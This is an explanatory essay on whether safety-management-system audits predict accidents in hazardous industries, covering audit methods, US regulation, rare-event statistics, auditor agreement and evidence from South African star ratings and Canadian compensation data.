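# Do Process and Management-System Audits Predict Safety in Hazardous Industries?

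## What a process audit checks and what it could predict

A process audit examines how an organization manages risk. The auditor looks at procedures, roles, records and daily practice, as well as the physical plant and the previous year's injury count. Oil refineries, offshore rigs, mines, nuclear reactors, airlines, hospitals and banks undergo process audits or similar reviews. Regulators and customers treat the results as evidence of which organizations are safe. But some organizations with good results have later had disasters, which raises the question of how much to trust the results.

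An auditor usually examines a safety management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and checks an organization uses to control its hazards. These systems are fairly new. Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, recounts that governments used to manage industrial safety through detailed rules and inspectors who checked that firms followed them. In the 1970s the Robens Committee in Britain recommended that managers take responsibility for the particular risks of their own business. Disasters such as the 1976 dioxin release at Seveso in Italy pushed regulators elsewhere in the same direction. Regulators now had to judge whether a system worked, which is harder than checking whether a firm had followed a rule. They also had to tell firms what a system should contain, and according to Thomas they mostly compiled what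 looked like best practice at the time. The standards that auditors check plants against are therefore based more on experience and common sense than on experiments.

### One plant, one audit

A hypothetical plant with 200 employees makes bleach from chlorine, which it stores in tanks and moves through pipes. In the United States, a plant holding enough chlorine falls under the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Employers must certify at least every three years that they have checked their own compliance. The purpose is to verify that procedures "are adequate and are being followed" (quoted in OSHA, 1995), and a procedure can easily meet only one of these conditions.

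OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* recommends that such an audit begin with planning. The lead auditor, who should be impartial toward the plant, turns each section of the standard into a checklist and picks a team. The team may be one knowledgeable person at a small plant, or may need to include specialists in process chemistry, instruments, maintenance and emergency planning at a large one.

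The team cannot read everything, so it takes samples. Sampling is a reasonable way to find bad habits, but it will probably miss a single dangerous exception. Suppose the bleach plant issued 3,000 work permits last year and the auditors read 60 of them. If 2% of the permits were defective, the chance that the sample contains no defective permit is about 0.98 to the power of 60, or 30%. If only one of the 3,000 was defective, the chance of missing it is 98%.

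Auditors next use documents, interviews and observation, which work best as checks on one another. In OSHA's example, on training, they read the written program to see whether its content is adequate, interview employees to find out what they know about emergency duties, and walk the site to watch what people do. If a night-shift operator at the bleach plant cannot say where the breathing apparatus hangs, even though according to the manual every operator practices the response to a chlorine leak once a year, the auditors record the discrepancy as a finding.

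An audit's findings depend heavily on how its checklist is worded. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins separates the share of safety tests that a plant completes on schedule from the share that the equipment fails. A plant can do well on either measure and badly on the other. If the bleach plant tested 98 of its 100 chlorine alarms on schedule and 15 of them failed, an auditor whose checklist covers only the schedule will give it nearly full marks.

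Some audits only list findings, while others turn them into a score, which requires deciding how many points each item is worth. *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments* (Bigelow and Robson, 2005) describes a scheme for mines that awarded 260 points for setting standards and having procedures to maintain them, but only 40 for observed compliance with the rules. A mine with excellent paperwork could therefore score well even if its crews often broke the rules. Auditors also often give the same site different scores, a problem called low inter-rater reliability.

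The last step is corrective action. Managers review the findings, set priorities and deadlines, and assign each item to someone. OSHA accepts a decision to take no action on a finding if they document why. Otherwise the employer must fix the deficiency and document the fix. The auditors' report describes the plant during the visit, but the plant's safety a year later depends much more on corrective action than on the report itself.

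### Who audits, who pays and what they conclude

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organization. In a first-party audit, a company audits itself. In a second-party audit, a customer audits its supplier. Outside bodies conduct third-party audits, either for certification or to meet a legal requirement. Research on whether audits predict safety draws on several of these types, and on related practices that people also call audits.

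| Type | Who does it | Who usually pays | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored process audit | The company's own staff, a customer or a consultant | The company or the customer | A number or grade for the management system |
| Certification | An outside certification body | The organization that wants the certificate | Pass or fail against a published standard |
| Government inspection | A public authority | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Which rules the site has broken, often with penalties |
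| Supervisory rating | Examiners from a public supervisor, as in banking | Taxpayers, or the banks through fees | A grade for the institution's condition and management |
| Audit of financial statements | An accounting firm | The company whose accounts they are | An opinion on whether the accounts are fairly presented |

Different kinds of audit support different conclusions. An accountant who gives a clean opinion has judged the company's accounts but has not guaranteed that the company will survive. A certificate shows only that a plant passed, so it doesn't distinguish an outstanding plant from one that barely passed. An inspector checks whether a plant follows legal rules, and a plant can follow all of them and still have a hazard that no rule covers.

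ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, only writes the standards, and separate certification bodies issue the certificates for what is often called "ISO certification". The certification bodies themselves may go unchecked. *What is certification*, from IAF, the former international association of accreditation bodies, notes that in most countries a certification body can choose whether to seek accreditation, which is outside confirmation of its competence.

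Bigelow and Robson point out that internal auditors often understand the system better but may have stronger conflicts of interest. Outsiders can have conflicts too, since a consultant may win further work depending on what the audit finds. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to require third-party audits at chemical facilities after a reportable accident, and barred the auditors from taking employment with the facility's owner for two years. In February 2026 EPA proposed either abolishing the requirement or keeping it for ten years and only for facilities with two accidents in five years (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). Both options would remove the two-year bar. In August the law firm Spencer Fane still expected a final rule before the end of the year.

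### Process safety and personal safety

Safety at the bleach plant can mean two fairly separate things. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from the industrial process. Personal safety means preventing everyday injuries to workers, such as falls and cuts.

A plant can be good at preventing everyday injuries and poor at preventing chemical leaks because the work is different. Suppose a bleach plant cuts its injuries from ten a year to two by fitting handrails, handing out better gloves and reminding people about wet floors. None of that slows the corrosion of a chlorine pipe. Stopping the corrosion takes engineers who know where to measure, a maintenance budget and a manager willing to shut down production for a repair. If the manager neglects this work, the corrosion can go years without hurting anyone, and the injury count stays low in the meantime.

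Hopkins observes that personal safety hazards cause most injuries and most deaths, so injury and fatality figures mainly reflect how well a company manages those hazards. He notes that nobody in aviation would judge the safety of an airline's flights by how often its staff miss work through injury. Yet heavy industry long made a similar mistake, most famously at BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had "primarily used injury rates to measure process safety performance" at its US refineries (quoted in American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2014).

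Some overlap between the two seems likely, since a management team that cares about safety might well be good at both. But the extent of that overlap has to be measured, and a study that links audit scores to fewer minor injuries, such as sprained ankles, doesn't do that.

A major accident, meaning a rare event that kills many people or destroys a facility, may never happen at a given site, so studies usually count precursor events instead. These are lesser failures, such as small leaks, that could have grown into major accidents. Hopkins's test for a measure is whether the event happens often enough in the period to give a meaningful rate. Deaths may be frequent enough across a whole industry but too rare at one plant, where leaks might be frequent enough. The bleach plant could count its chlorine leaks each quarter and learn something from the trend.

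### Three claims that people run together

People who say that audits "work" may mean that audits identify safer organizations, make organizations safer, or warn of major accidents. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

To show that audits identify safer organizations, a researcher needs audit results from many sites and each site's later safety record. An audit's predictive validity is how closely its results correlate with those records, whatever the reason for the correlation. For example, well-run companies may score well and also have been safer before any audit. That would be a selection effect, but a customer could still use the audit results to choose between two suppliers.

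A government deciding whether to require audits needs to know whether the audit itself causes an improvement, which is called a treatment effect. This requires a good estimate of what would have happened without the audit. The most reliable way to get one is to choose at random which sites are audited. If that isn't possible, researchers can compare how accident rates changed at audited sites with how they changed at similar unaudited sites over the same years.

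Evidence that safety management systems reduce accidents doesn't show that auditing them adds anything. In a literature review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Thomas found 37 relevant studies, several of which reported significantly lower accident rates at organizations with certified systems. He concluded that adopting such systems does appear to reduce accidents. That may be right, but the rates could also be lower because careful firms are more likely to get certified.

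EPA's second option has a related problem. The agency concedes that it has little data on what third-party audits achieve, and it hopes to fill the gap partly by comparing accidents at facilities before and after their audits. But these facilities would be chosen because they had just had an unusually bad period, and accidents tend to fall after such periods even without intervention. In EPA's own figures, 522 of the 801 facilities that had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013 did not have another within ten years. If the agency had sent auditors to all 801 and the audits had had no effect, 65% of the facilities would still have looked like successes. The share would differ under the proposed trigger of two accidents, but without a comparison group the ten years of data could mislead badly.

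The two claims can also conflict. Suppose the bleach plant gets a terrible score, and its alarmed managers fix everything on the list. The plant then has a safe decade after a terrible score. If enough plants respond this way, audits that prevent many accidents will look useless as predictors.

The claim that audits warn of major accidents is the hardest to support. It requires findings dated before the accident that identify the hazard which later caused the damage. It also requires the findings from similar plants that had no accident, which people tend to forget. If the audit of the bleach plant lists 40 deficiencies and a chlorine pipe later bursts, investigators will focus on the one about overdue pipe inspections. But if audits of every chlorine plant in the country list the same deficiency, it was not a warning of this accident in particular. Most of the literature covers ordinary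 injuries, which cannot show whether audits warn of major accidents. Only 14 of the 37 studies that Thomas found dealt with systems meant to prevent rare, catastrophic accidents.

### Four ways a disaster can follow an audit

Suppose the pipe bursts eighteen months after the audit because corrosion had thinned the metal under the insulation, where nobody could see it. At least four different situations could have produced the audit report.

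The auditor may have wrongly approved the plant through haste, ignorance or reluctance to upset a client, even though thickness readings in the files showed the metal wearing away. The EPA says that it and the US Chemical Safety Board have cited poor compliance audits as contributing to the severity of past chemical accidents.

An auditor may also find a fault that nobody fixes. For example, the auditor may report that pipe inspections are overdue, but managers give the item a low priority or close it once someone has written a new inspection procedure, even though nobody has inspected the pipe.

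In another version, the hazard was outside the audit's scope. The auditors had come to check training and work permits, and their checklist had no entry for corrosion. This happens with real checklists. Bigelow and Robson report that critics of the mining scheme found it completely overlooked major mining hazards while covering minor ones in detail.

Finally, the organization may have hidden the problem, for example if a supervisor invented the thickness readings or staff steered the auditors away from that part of the site.

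These stories have different implications for the three claims. An ignored finding is evidence that the auditor can spot problems, but it counts against the idea that audits make plants safer. When the hazard was outside the audit's scope, the auditor's conclusions may still be accurate, and the mistake may be that someone read a narrow result as a general assurance. Wrongful approval and concealment both produce a false pass, but wrongful approval calls for better or more independent auditors, while concealment calls for auditors who take their own measurements instead of relying on the plant's records.

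Those last two can be hard to tell apart, because one can always say that a sharper auditor would have seen through the deception. In the disasters examined later, a case counts as concealment if the plant falsified or withheld what the auditor needed, and as wrongful approval if the evidence was available to the auditor, who passed the plant anyway. Many disasters will fit more than one description, particularly where several auditors visited over the years.

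## Why rare disasters make audits hard to test

Even if every auditor were honest and competent, it would be hard to show that their verdicts predict disasters, because there are so few disasters to predict. The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If a group of sites has λ disasters on average over some period, the probability that it has exactly x of them is

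P(x) = λ^x × e^(−λ) / x!

For x = 0 this is e^(−λ). Suppose the hypothetical bleach plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year. Over 20 years λ is 0.02, and the chance of no disaster is 98%. At a plant ten times as dangerous it is still 82%, so 20 years without a disaster is weak evidence of which plant is safer.

The same formula shows how much we can infer from a clean record. Suppose n site-years pass without a disaster, where a site-year is one site operating for one year. If disasters occur at a rate of r per site-year, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming that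 no patient had died in their series of operations.

The US Energy Information Administration (2026), in *U.S. refining capacity decreased during 2025*, counted 130 operable refineries. A year without a disaster at any of them would show only that the yearly rate per refinery was below 3/130, or about 1 in 43. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 site-years without a disaster, or about 23 years across all 130 refineries.

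A single plant can prove even less from its own accident record. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems*, looked at chemical accidents serious enough that US facilities had to report them to EPA. These are much more common than disasters, but the average facility had only about one every 40 years. They conclude that a facility cannot use its own accident reports to verify whether its safety system works. By the rule of three, it would need about 120 years without a reportable accident to show that it was safer than average.

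The bound of 3/n is an upper limit, not a best guess. For a plant with 50 years without a disaster, it is 6% a year, far higher than most engineers would believe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later risk calculations to be cautious may backfire. It recommends using all other available information about the risk. An audit could supply some of that information, but only if somebody has shown that audit results are related to disasters.

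### How many disasters a test needs

Suppose that sites that fail an audit have one disaster per 1,000 site-years, and sites that pass have half as many. A researcher wants to detect this difference with 5% significance and 80% power. That means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the audit is useless, and an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it is real. The calculation has four steps:

1. The researcher follows both groups for the same number of site-years. If the audit is useless, each disaster is equally likely to strike either group, so the chance that it strikes a failing site is 1/2. If failing sites have twice the rate, the chance is 2/3.
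2. The problem is now the same as testing whether a coin is fair. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, describe this standard method, which treats the total number of disasters as fixed and asks how they divide between the groups.
3. The significance level corresponds to 1.96 standard errors and the power to 0.84, so the number of disasters needed is approximately [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]², which is about 68.
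4. The average rate across the two groups is 0.75 disasters per 1,000 site-years. Collecting 68 disasters therefore takes about 91,000 site-years.

The 130 US refineries would need 700 years to accumulate that much experience. A better statistical test would not help much. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's improved method cuts the observation time needed in one of their examples by only 7%. In that example, an aircraft part fails four times per 100 flying hours and its replacement fails twice. This is also a twofold difference, but the parts fail so often that a fleet of 30 planes can test it in about 100 hours per plane.

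A bigger difference between passing and failing sites would be easier to detect. If passing sites had a fifth of the failing sites' disaster rate, a study would need about 15 disasters and 25,000 site-years by the same formula, or a little under 200 years of US refining.

Combining many sites also helps. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) reports that about 1 in 900 of the 15,219 facilities in EPA's chemical accident database, or about 17, had a fatal accident in five years. At that rate, the database would yield 68 in roughly 20 years. A useful test might be possible if regulators had kept comparable audit results for all of these facilities. Bank failures are common enough to study this way, but there are far too few developers of advanced AI for the method to work there.

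Small studies often find no significant difference, which people can easily mistake for evidence that audits don't work. With only ten disasters, a researcher would detect the twofold difference about one time in ten. In *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety systems and injuries*, Hedlund (2014) makes this objection to influential studies that found no relationship between South African mine ratings and accidents.

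### A disaster at a site that passed

Now consider a much better audit. The average site has a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000. Auditors fail 80% of the sites that are headed for disaster that year, and 10% of the rest. Among 100,000 sites, the results would be:

| Audit result | Disaster that year | No disaster | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 80 | 9,990 | 10,070 | 1 in 126 |
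| Passed | 20 | 89,910 | 89,930 | 1 in 4,497 |
| All sites | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A failed site is about 36 times as risky as a passed one, which is useful information for an insurer or regulator. Yet over 99% of the failed sites have no disaster that year, and a fifth of the disasters happen at sites that passed. Closing every failed site would prevent 80 disasters, but it would also close 9,990 sites that would have been fine. Sending engineers to take a closer look at all the failed sites would make more sense.

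A disaster at a site that passed its audit is some evidence against the auditors, but it refutes only the claim that passing sites never have disasters, not the claim that they have fewer. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the auditors are as good as in the table or that they fail 10% of sites at random. If the auditors are that good, the chance that a given disaster strikes a passed site is 20%. If they fail sites at random, it is 90%. One disaster at a passed site should therefore raise the person's belief that the auditors fail sites at random from 50% to about 82%. One disaster at a failed site should instead lower it from 50% to about 11%.

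Three disasters would usually be enough to recognize auditors this good. There would be a 90% chance that at least two had struck failed sites, compared with 3% if the auditors had failed sites at random. At one disaster per 1,000 site-years, US refineries would have three in about 23 years. The shortage of disasters therefore mainly makes it hard to judge audits of middling value, such as one that finds a twofold difference in risk between sites.

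### Unreliable, crowded and missing scores

The calculations so far assume that an audit gives a clear verdict and that researchers can see every result. In practice, auditors disagree about scores, and accident counts vary by luck. Both kinds of noise weaken the correlation that a researcher observes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

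Reliability here is the share of the variation between sites that comes from real differences rather than chance. For accident counts, we can estimate it using the Poisson distribution, in which the variance due to chance equals the average count. The average facility in Rosenthal and colleagues' data had about three recordable injuries a year, so the variance due to chance is about 3. If the facilities' underlying injury rates have a standard deviation of 1 per year, and so a variance of 1, the reliability of one year's count is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25.

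If the reliability of the audit score is 0.64, the square root in the formula is 0.4. A true correlation of −0.5 between audit scores and injuries would then appear as −0.2. With the same significance and power as before, a researcher would need about 29 sites to detect a correlation of −0.5, but about 194 to detect −0.2.

The problem is far worse for disasters. If the yearly risk across sites averages 1 in 1,000, with a standard deviation also of 1 in 1,000, the reliability of one year's disaster count is about 0.001. Even an audit that measured every site's risk perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.03 with that year's disasters.

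Researchers can use this formula to explain away any weak result, so they should apply it only with measured reliabilities. They should also consider which noise to correct for. A customer choosing a supplier cares about the supplier's real danger, so correcting for luck in the injury count is reasonable, and gives −0.4 in the example. But the customer has to use the audit score with its noise, and correcting for that noise would describe a more reliable audit than the one available.

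Another obstacle is the ceiling effect, in which most scores are near the top of the scale. In Hedlund's data on South African manufacturers, about 70% of the ratings were four stars or better on a scale that went up to five stars plus an elite award. If nearly every site has a high rating, the ratings can explain little about why some sites have more accidents than others. A researcher may then find no correlation even if auditors could easily tell a terrible site from a good one.

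Some audit results are also missing for reasons connected with accidents. In the South African scheme, a site's star rating depended partly on its injuries in the previous year. Hedlund describes a safety officer who concealed the deaths of two contractors from auditors by letting the company's rating lapse. If researchers leave out the unrated years, the deaths disappear from the comparison and rated companies look safer than they are. Hedlund tried to reduce this bias by applying a company's rating to nearby years in which it had skipped the audit.

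### Disasters that the audit prevented

Repairs prompted by an audit also make the audit look like a worse predictor. In the table above, auditors fail 80 sites that would have a disaster without repairs. Suppose the managers of 60 of these sites find the fault and fix it in time. Disasters then strike only 20 failed sites, the same number as passed sites, and a failed site appears to be 9 times as risky as a passed one instead of 36 times.

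If managers prevented 78 of the 80 disasters at failed sites, those sites would have a slightly lower disaster rate than sites that passed. Sites that passed would account for 20 of the 22 remaining disasters, so journalists would probably conclude that the audits were worthless, even though the audits had reduced disasters by 78%.

A poor correlation between audit results and later disasters could mean that managers fixed the problems auditors found, but it would look much the same if auditors had failed sites at random and nobody had fixed anything. Records of what managers repaired after the audit would help to distinguish these possibilities. So would a comparison with similar sites that had no audit, since audits would reduce total disasters only in the first case.

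### Studying only the disasters

Most detailed knowledge of how safety systems fail comes from accident investigations. For example, a European guidance document quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues states that management failures contributed to "over 85 per cent" of major accidents reported under EU rules. This figure helped justify requiring chemical plants to have safety management systems, but it covers only plants that had accidents.

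Suppose investigators examined plants without accidents just as thoroughly. If they found similar management failures at 85% of them, the failures would not help predict which plants will have accidents. If they found such failures at 40%, the odds of having them would be 8.5 times as high at the accident plants. The 85% figure for accident plants is consistent with both possibilities. Accident investigators also know what went wrong and search for its causes, so they may well find faults that an ordinary audit would miss or consider minor.

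Rosenthal and colleagues propose a better method, which medical researchers often use to study rare diseases. They would take 100 sites that had a serious accident and 100 that did not, matched on features such as their processes and chemicals, and compare the two groups' safety survey responses or audit results. This sample would be roughly large enough to detect a weakness present at 60% of the accident sites and 40% of the others. Because the researchers would start from accidents that had already happened, they wouldn't have to follow thousands of sites and wait for new ones.

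The timing of the audits matters, however, because an accident may lead managers to rewrite their procedures and may change how employees answer questions about safety. Results from before the accident would therefore be much more convincing than a survey taken afterwards. Rosenthal and colleagues also suggest following the same 200 sites for another five years, which would avoid this problem but provide fewer accidents to study.

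### Injuries as a stand-in

Because disasters are rare, researchers usually count something more common. Injuries are the easiest choice, since most companies already record them. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a company where safety survey scores at just 12 facilities had a correlation of −0.87 with injury rates over three years. Explosions are so rare that a researcher could learn almost nothing about them from 12 facilities.

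The argument for using injuries is that personal and process safety may overlap. When the chemical company DuPont restructured in the late 1980s and gave safety less emphasis, lost-workday injuries in one of its most safety-conscious departments rose from one or two a year to ten in six months. Rosenthal and colleagues speculate that the company's defenses against major accidents also weakened, but they have no data on this.

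Routine injuries and major chemical accidents are probably only loosely connected. Often a single safeguard, such as training, protects a worker from a routine injury. A major accident generally requires several safeguards to fail, and they often fail gradually and without affecting production.

Elliott and colleagues tested the connection between injury rates and chemical accidents by matching EPA's accident records with OSHA's injury records for 1,086 US facilities from 1996 to 2000. Facilities that had an accident involving death, evacuation, sheltering, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage had injury rates 24% lower than the others. The type of work probably explains the difference. Poultry processors, for example, have many injuries but relatively small quantities of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries but much more dangerous processes.

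The researchers therefore adjusted for hazard, using the number of regulated chemicals at each facility and the amount of each in storage, and then found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and chemical accidents. Facilities with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year appeared more likely to have chemical accidents that hurt people, but this could easily have been chance. Only 95 facilities in the analysis had an accident with injuries and only 53 had one with the other consequences, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Very high injury rates may still be a warning sign, but the data do not support treating low rates as evidence that a major accident is unlikely.

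### Precursor events as a stand-in

Audits may be easier to test against small leaks and fires, which are more common than major accidents and can have the same causes. In British figures reproduced by Rosenthal and colleagues, about 1,200 major-hazard sites had 21 major accidents in five years, but 800 lesser "dangerous occurrences" such as leaks and fires.

Even so, a site averages only about one dangerous occurrence every seven or eight years. There is also little sign in the national totals that major accidents and dangerous occurrences rise and fall together. Between the first and last of the five years, major accidents fell from ten to one, while dangerous occurrences fell only from 177 to 152. With so few major accidents, the difference may be due to chance.

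Even common precursors to disasters are useless for testing an audit if the sample is too small. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a European study that tested an audit at six chemical sites and found no robust correlation between its results and leaks or injuries. With six sites, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the audit's results would have needed to track leaks or injuries extremely closely to pass.

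*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) used a larger sample of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer. The study surveyed them about process safety climate, meaning their perceptions of the company's process safety policies, procedures and practices. It then compared each site's average answers with its environmental releases, fires, explosions and property damage in the year before and the year after. Sites whose employees reported good housekeeping later had fewer minor fires and explosions (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer moderately serious environmental releases (−0.42). Reports that safety problems were corrected promptly also predicted fewer of both (−0.34 and −0.29).

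These results are weaker than they may appear. The survey had 12 questions, and the researchers correlated each one with 12 measures of later incidents. Only 5 of these 144 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the 7 or so expected by chance. All 5 were in the expected direction and involved just two questions, so they may well reflect something real, but they need confirmation at other companies. The researchers also did not adjust for how large or hazardous each site was.

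One question was whether management focused on process safety in audits and inspections. Employees' answers had almost no relationship with incidents, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.07. The question measured employees' impressions, not audit results, so this doesn't show that the company's audits were useless. A ceiling effect may also have weakened the correlations, since the average answer was 4.2 out of 5 and the company had a strong safety record. Incidents in the most serious category, such as those with over $150,000 of property damage, were too rare to analyze.

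Precursor counts also depend on what people report. If an audit leads the bleach plant's operators to record small leaks they used to ignore, the plant will seem to be getting more dangerous as it improves. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting events that are hard to hide, such as fires that the fire brigade attends, but these are less common.

Thomas found only four studies that compared safety management systems with objective safety records in industries prone to rare catastrophes, and their findings were inconsistent. He suggests that the rarity of serious failures may partly explain this. Researchers could test audits against leaks instead of explosions, but to justify this they would have to show that sites with more leaks later have more explosions, which requires data on a large number of explosions. An industry could do that study once, with data from many companies and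 countries, and then use leaks to test any number of audits.

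## Safety audit scores and later injury rates

Most researchers who test audits compare audit results with ordinary worker injuries. The best-known early tests were of audits that grade a site from one to five stars.

### How hundreds of questions become stars

The International Loss Control Institute in the United States published the first manual for its International Safety Rating System in 1978. Bigelow and Robson report that a later edition had 627 questions, although auditors asked as few as 100 at sites aiming for fewer than five stars. The version for mines had almost 1,000 questions. As mentioned earlier, the scheme gave 260 points for standards and procedures but only 40 for observed compliance. The manual apparently gave no reason for these weights.

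South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) built its Five-Star System on similar ideas. In the version that Hedlund studied, auditors scored about 300 items. For the item on stacking goods, they checked that no stack was taller than three times its shortest base, and asked who was responsible for safe stacking and how the company knew that these people were qualified. The company's points, as a percentage of the maximum, made up its effort score. The auditors also looked at disabling injuries, meaning those that cost a worker at least one workday or shift, usually over the previous year. A company had to meet both conditions for its stars:

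| Stars | Minimum effort score | Maximum disabling injuries per 200,000 hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 61% | 3 |
| 2 | 51% | 4 |
| 1 | 40% | 5 |

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year. A factory with 100 employees, an effort score of 95% and two disabling injuries therefore got four stars instead of five.

The injury limit made it harder to earn five stars through paperwork alone, but it also makes it harder to use the stars to test the auditors' judgment. Companies with many injuries one year tend to have many the next, so the stars would probably correlate with later injuries even if auditors had picked the effort scores at random. A researcher testing the auditors' judgment would have to use only the effort score.

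### Stars and deaths in South Africa

South African mines adopted star ratings in the 1980s, and their recorded injury rates fell fast. Eisner and Leger (1988), in *Safety in South African mines*, found no evidence that the mines had become safer, because the rate of fatal accidents had stayed about the same for a decade. Minor injuries are much easier to leave out of a mine's records than deaths. Eisner and Leger suspected that mines were reporting fewer of their injuries and that the star ratings had encouraged this.

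In another paper that year, which Bigelow and Robson summarize, the same researchers compared stars with accident rates at 33 work sites. If mines with more stars are safer, the correlations should be clearly negative. They were −0.14 in 1985 and −0.23 in 1986 for deaths, and 0.07 and 0.02 for reportable injuries. None was statistically significant, but a study of 33 sites could reliably detect only a correlation of about −0.47 or stronger.

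The star ratings also had a severe ceiling effect. In 1986, 58% of the mines had five stars and 27% had four. Eisner and Leger found this suspicious, because a mine needed at least 90% on every element of the audit to get five stars, and several five-star mines regularly had multiple deaths a year. They admitted to a "strong, though unproved, presumption" that the auditing was biased.

Guastello reached a similar conclusion in 1991, using data from South African gold mines, Australian coal mines and North American companies. He wrote that the international system had "no discernible effect on accident rates". Hedlund notes that Guastello retracted the significance tests two years later, though not because of low statistical power.

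In 1995 the Leon Commission, a South African inquiry into mine safety, found no basis for encouraging mines to adopt star-rating systems. One of its reasons was that very large disasters kept happening at mines with many stars. This is fairly weak evidence, because when 85% of mines have four or five stars, most disasters will probably happen at those mines even if mines with more stars are safer. The commission also found no perceptible effect on the industry's total deaths and major injuries, which is stronger evidence against the systems.

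Hedlund thought that the critics had concluded too much from data that could hardly have shown a relationship. He wrote to all 399 manufacturing companies that NOSA had rated at least once between 1997 and 1999, and got 234 usable replies. He then compared their deaths and permanently disabling injuries, such as the loss of a limb, with the number expected at the average rate for South African manufacturing:

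| Rating | Deaths | Expected deaths | Permanently disabling injuries | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three stars | 5 | 5.4 | 26 | 47 |
| Four stars | 15 | 12.8 | 28 | 136 |
| Five stars | 9 | 13.5 | 45 | 176 |
| Elite award | 0 | 5.9 | 8 | 60 |
| All | 29 | 37.6 | 107 | 419 |

Hedlund concludes that the star ratings are a sound but imperfect predictor of injury rates. The companies with the elite award look the most impressive, with no deaths, but this is partly because NOSA gave the award only to companies without deaths and withdrew it if they had one.

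Combining them with the five-star companies avoids most of this problem. The combined group had 9 deaths in about 151,000 employee-years, while companies with fewer stars had 20 in about 142,000. The combined group's death rate was less than half as high, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that companies with five stars were safer.

The rated companies had only a quarter of the expected number of permanently disabling injuries, but five-star companies had a slightly higher rate than four-star companies. Hedlund finds it odd that the same companies had nearly as many deaths as average. He suggests that the national statistics may be inaccurate, or that fatal accidents have different causes. Companies may also have left injuries out of their replies, since they were reporting their own records from up to three years earlier.

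About a third of the companies had skipped at least one annual audit, and Hedlund filled many of these gaps with the same company's ratings from nearby years. But he suspects that less committed companies left the scheme after a death, which would make companies with few stars look safer than they were.

In the survey, 72% of respondents disagreed that their company could hide a sensitive safety issue from a NOSA auditor. Companies that thought they could were more likely to admit that safety gave way to other priorities when they got busy. But they did not have significantly fewer stars, so some of them may have been right that they could hide problems from auditors.

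### How often auditors agree

A company with poor safety can get a good score even without deception, because two honest auditors may judge the same site differently. *Measurement properties of occupational health and safety management audits* (Robson and Bigelow, 2010) identified 17 audit methods in the literature, but researchers had formally tested agreement between auditors for only three. The paper describes that agreement as often unacceptably low.

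The usual measure of agreement between auditors is weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when their scores are close. It is 0 if auditors agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. Researchers often want a value of at least 0.7.

Bigelow and Robson describe how the Finnish researcher Kuusisto tested an audit in which the auditor rates a company's safety activities from poor to excellent. At six American workplaces, he compared his ratings with those of people who worked there, and the kappas ranged from −0.03 to 0.46. His ratings agreed more closely with those of his own students at three Finnish companies, with kappas from 0.36 to 0.83. He then designed a new audit and tried the final version at one company, where the kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.58. He agreed most with the managing director, who was also the safety manager, and least with the employees'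 safety representative.

Dyjack and colleagues gave auditors a much better chance to agree. Both of their auditors had helped design the audit, held doctorates and had more than 15 years of experience. They visited four workplaces for a day each and independently scored 102 requirements from 0 to 5. The kappas were still only 0.12 to 0.28, and the simple correlations between their scores were 0.21 to 0.50. The researchers thought the short visits and the six-point scale might partly explain the low agreement. They also kept the auditors from discussing what they saw, which auditors would normally do.

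These figures measure disagreement over individual requirements, and some of it cancels out in a total score. The two auditors' average scores for a workplace differed by 0.07 to 0.47 points. A difference of 0.47 is about 9% of the scale, which could decide whether a borderline site passes. If nearly all sites score between 4 and 5, it could also hide the real differences between them.

Auditors of hazardous sites seem to agree more, but the evidence is thin. At an ammonia storage facility, two auditors' scores were within one point of each other 85% of the time on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement. If both auditors had given only sevens and eights, their scores would always have been within one point of each other, regardless of conditions at the site.

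### Audited and certified firms in Canada

Canadian researchers have much better data, because provincial workers' compensation boards hold injury claims for thousands of firms. In Ontario, researchers obtained audit results and claims for 1,240 firms that went through the Workwell audit program between 2007 and 2010. The audit had 122 items in 17 groups. Items within each group gave highly consistent results, but the researchers could not establish that the scores predicted later claims. In 2017, they warned against treating audit scores as an early indicator of safety without evidence that the scores predict it.

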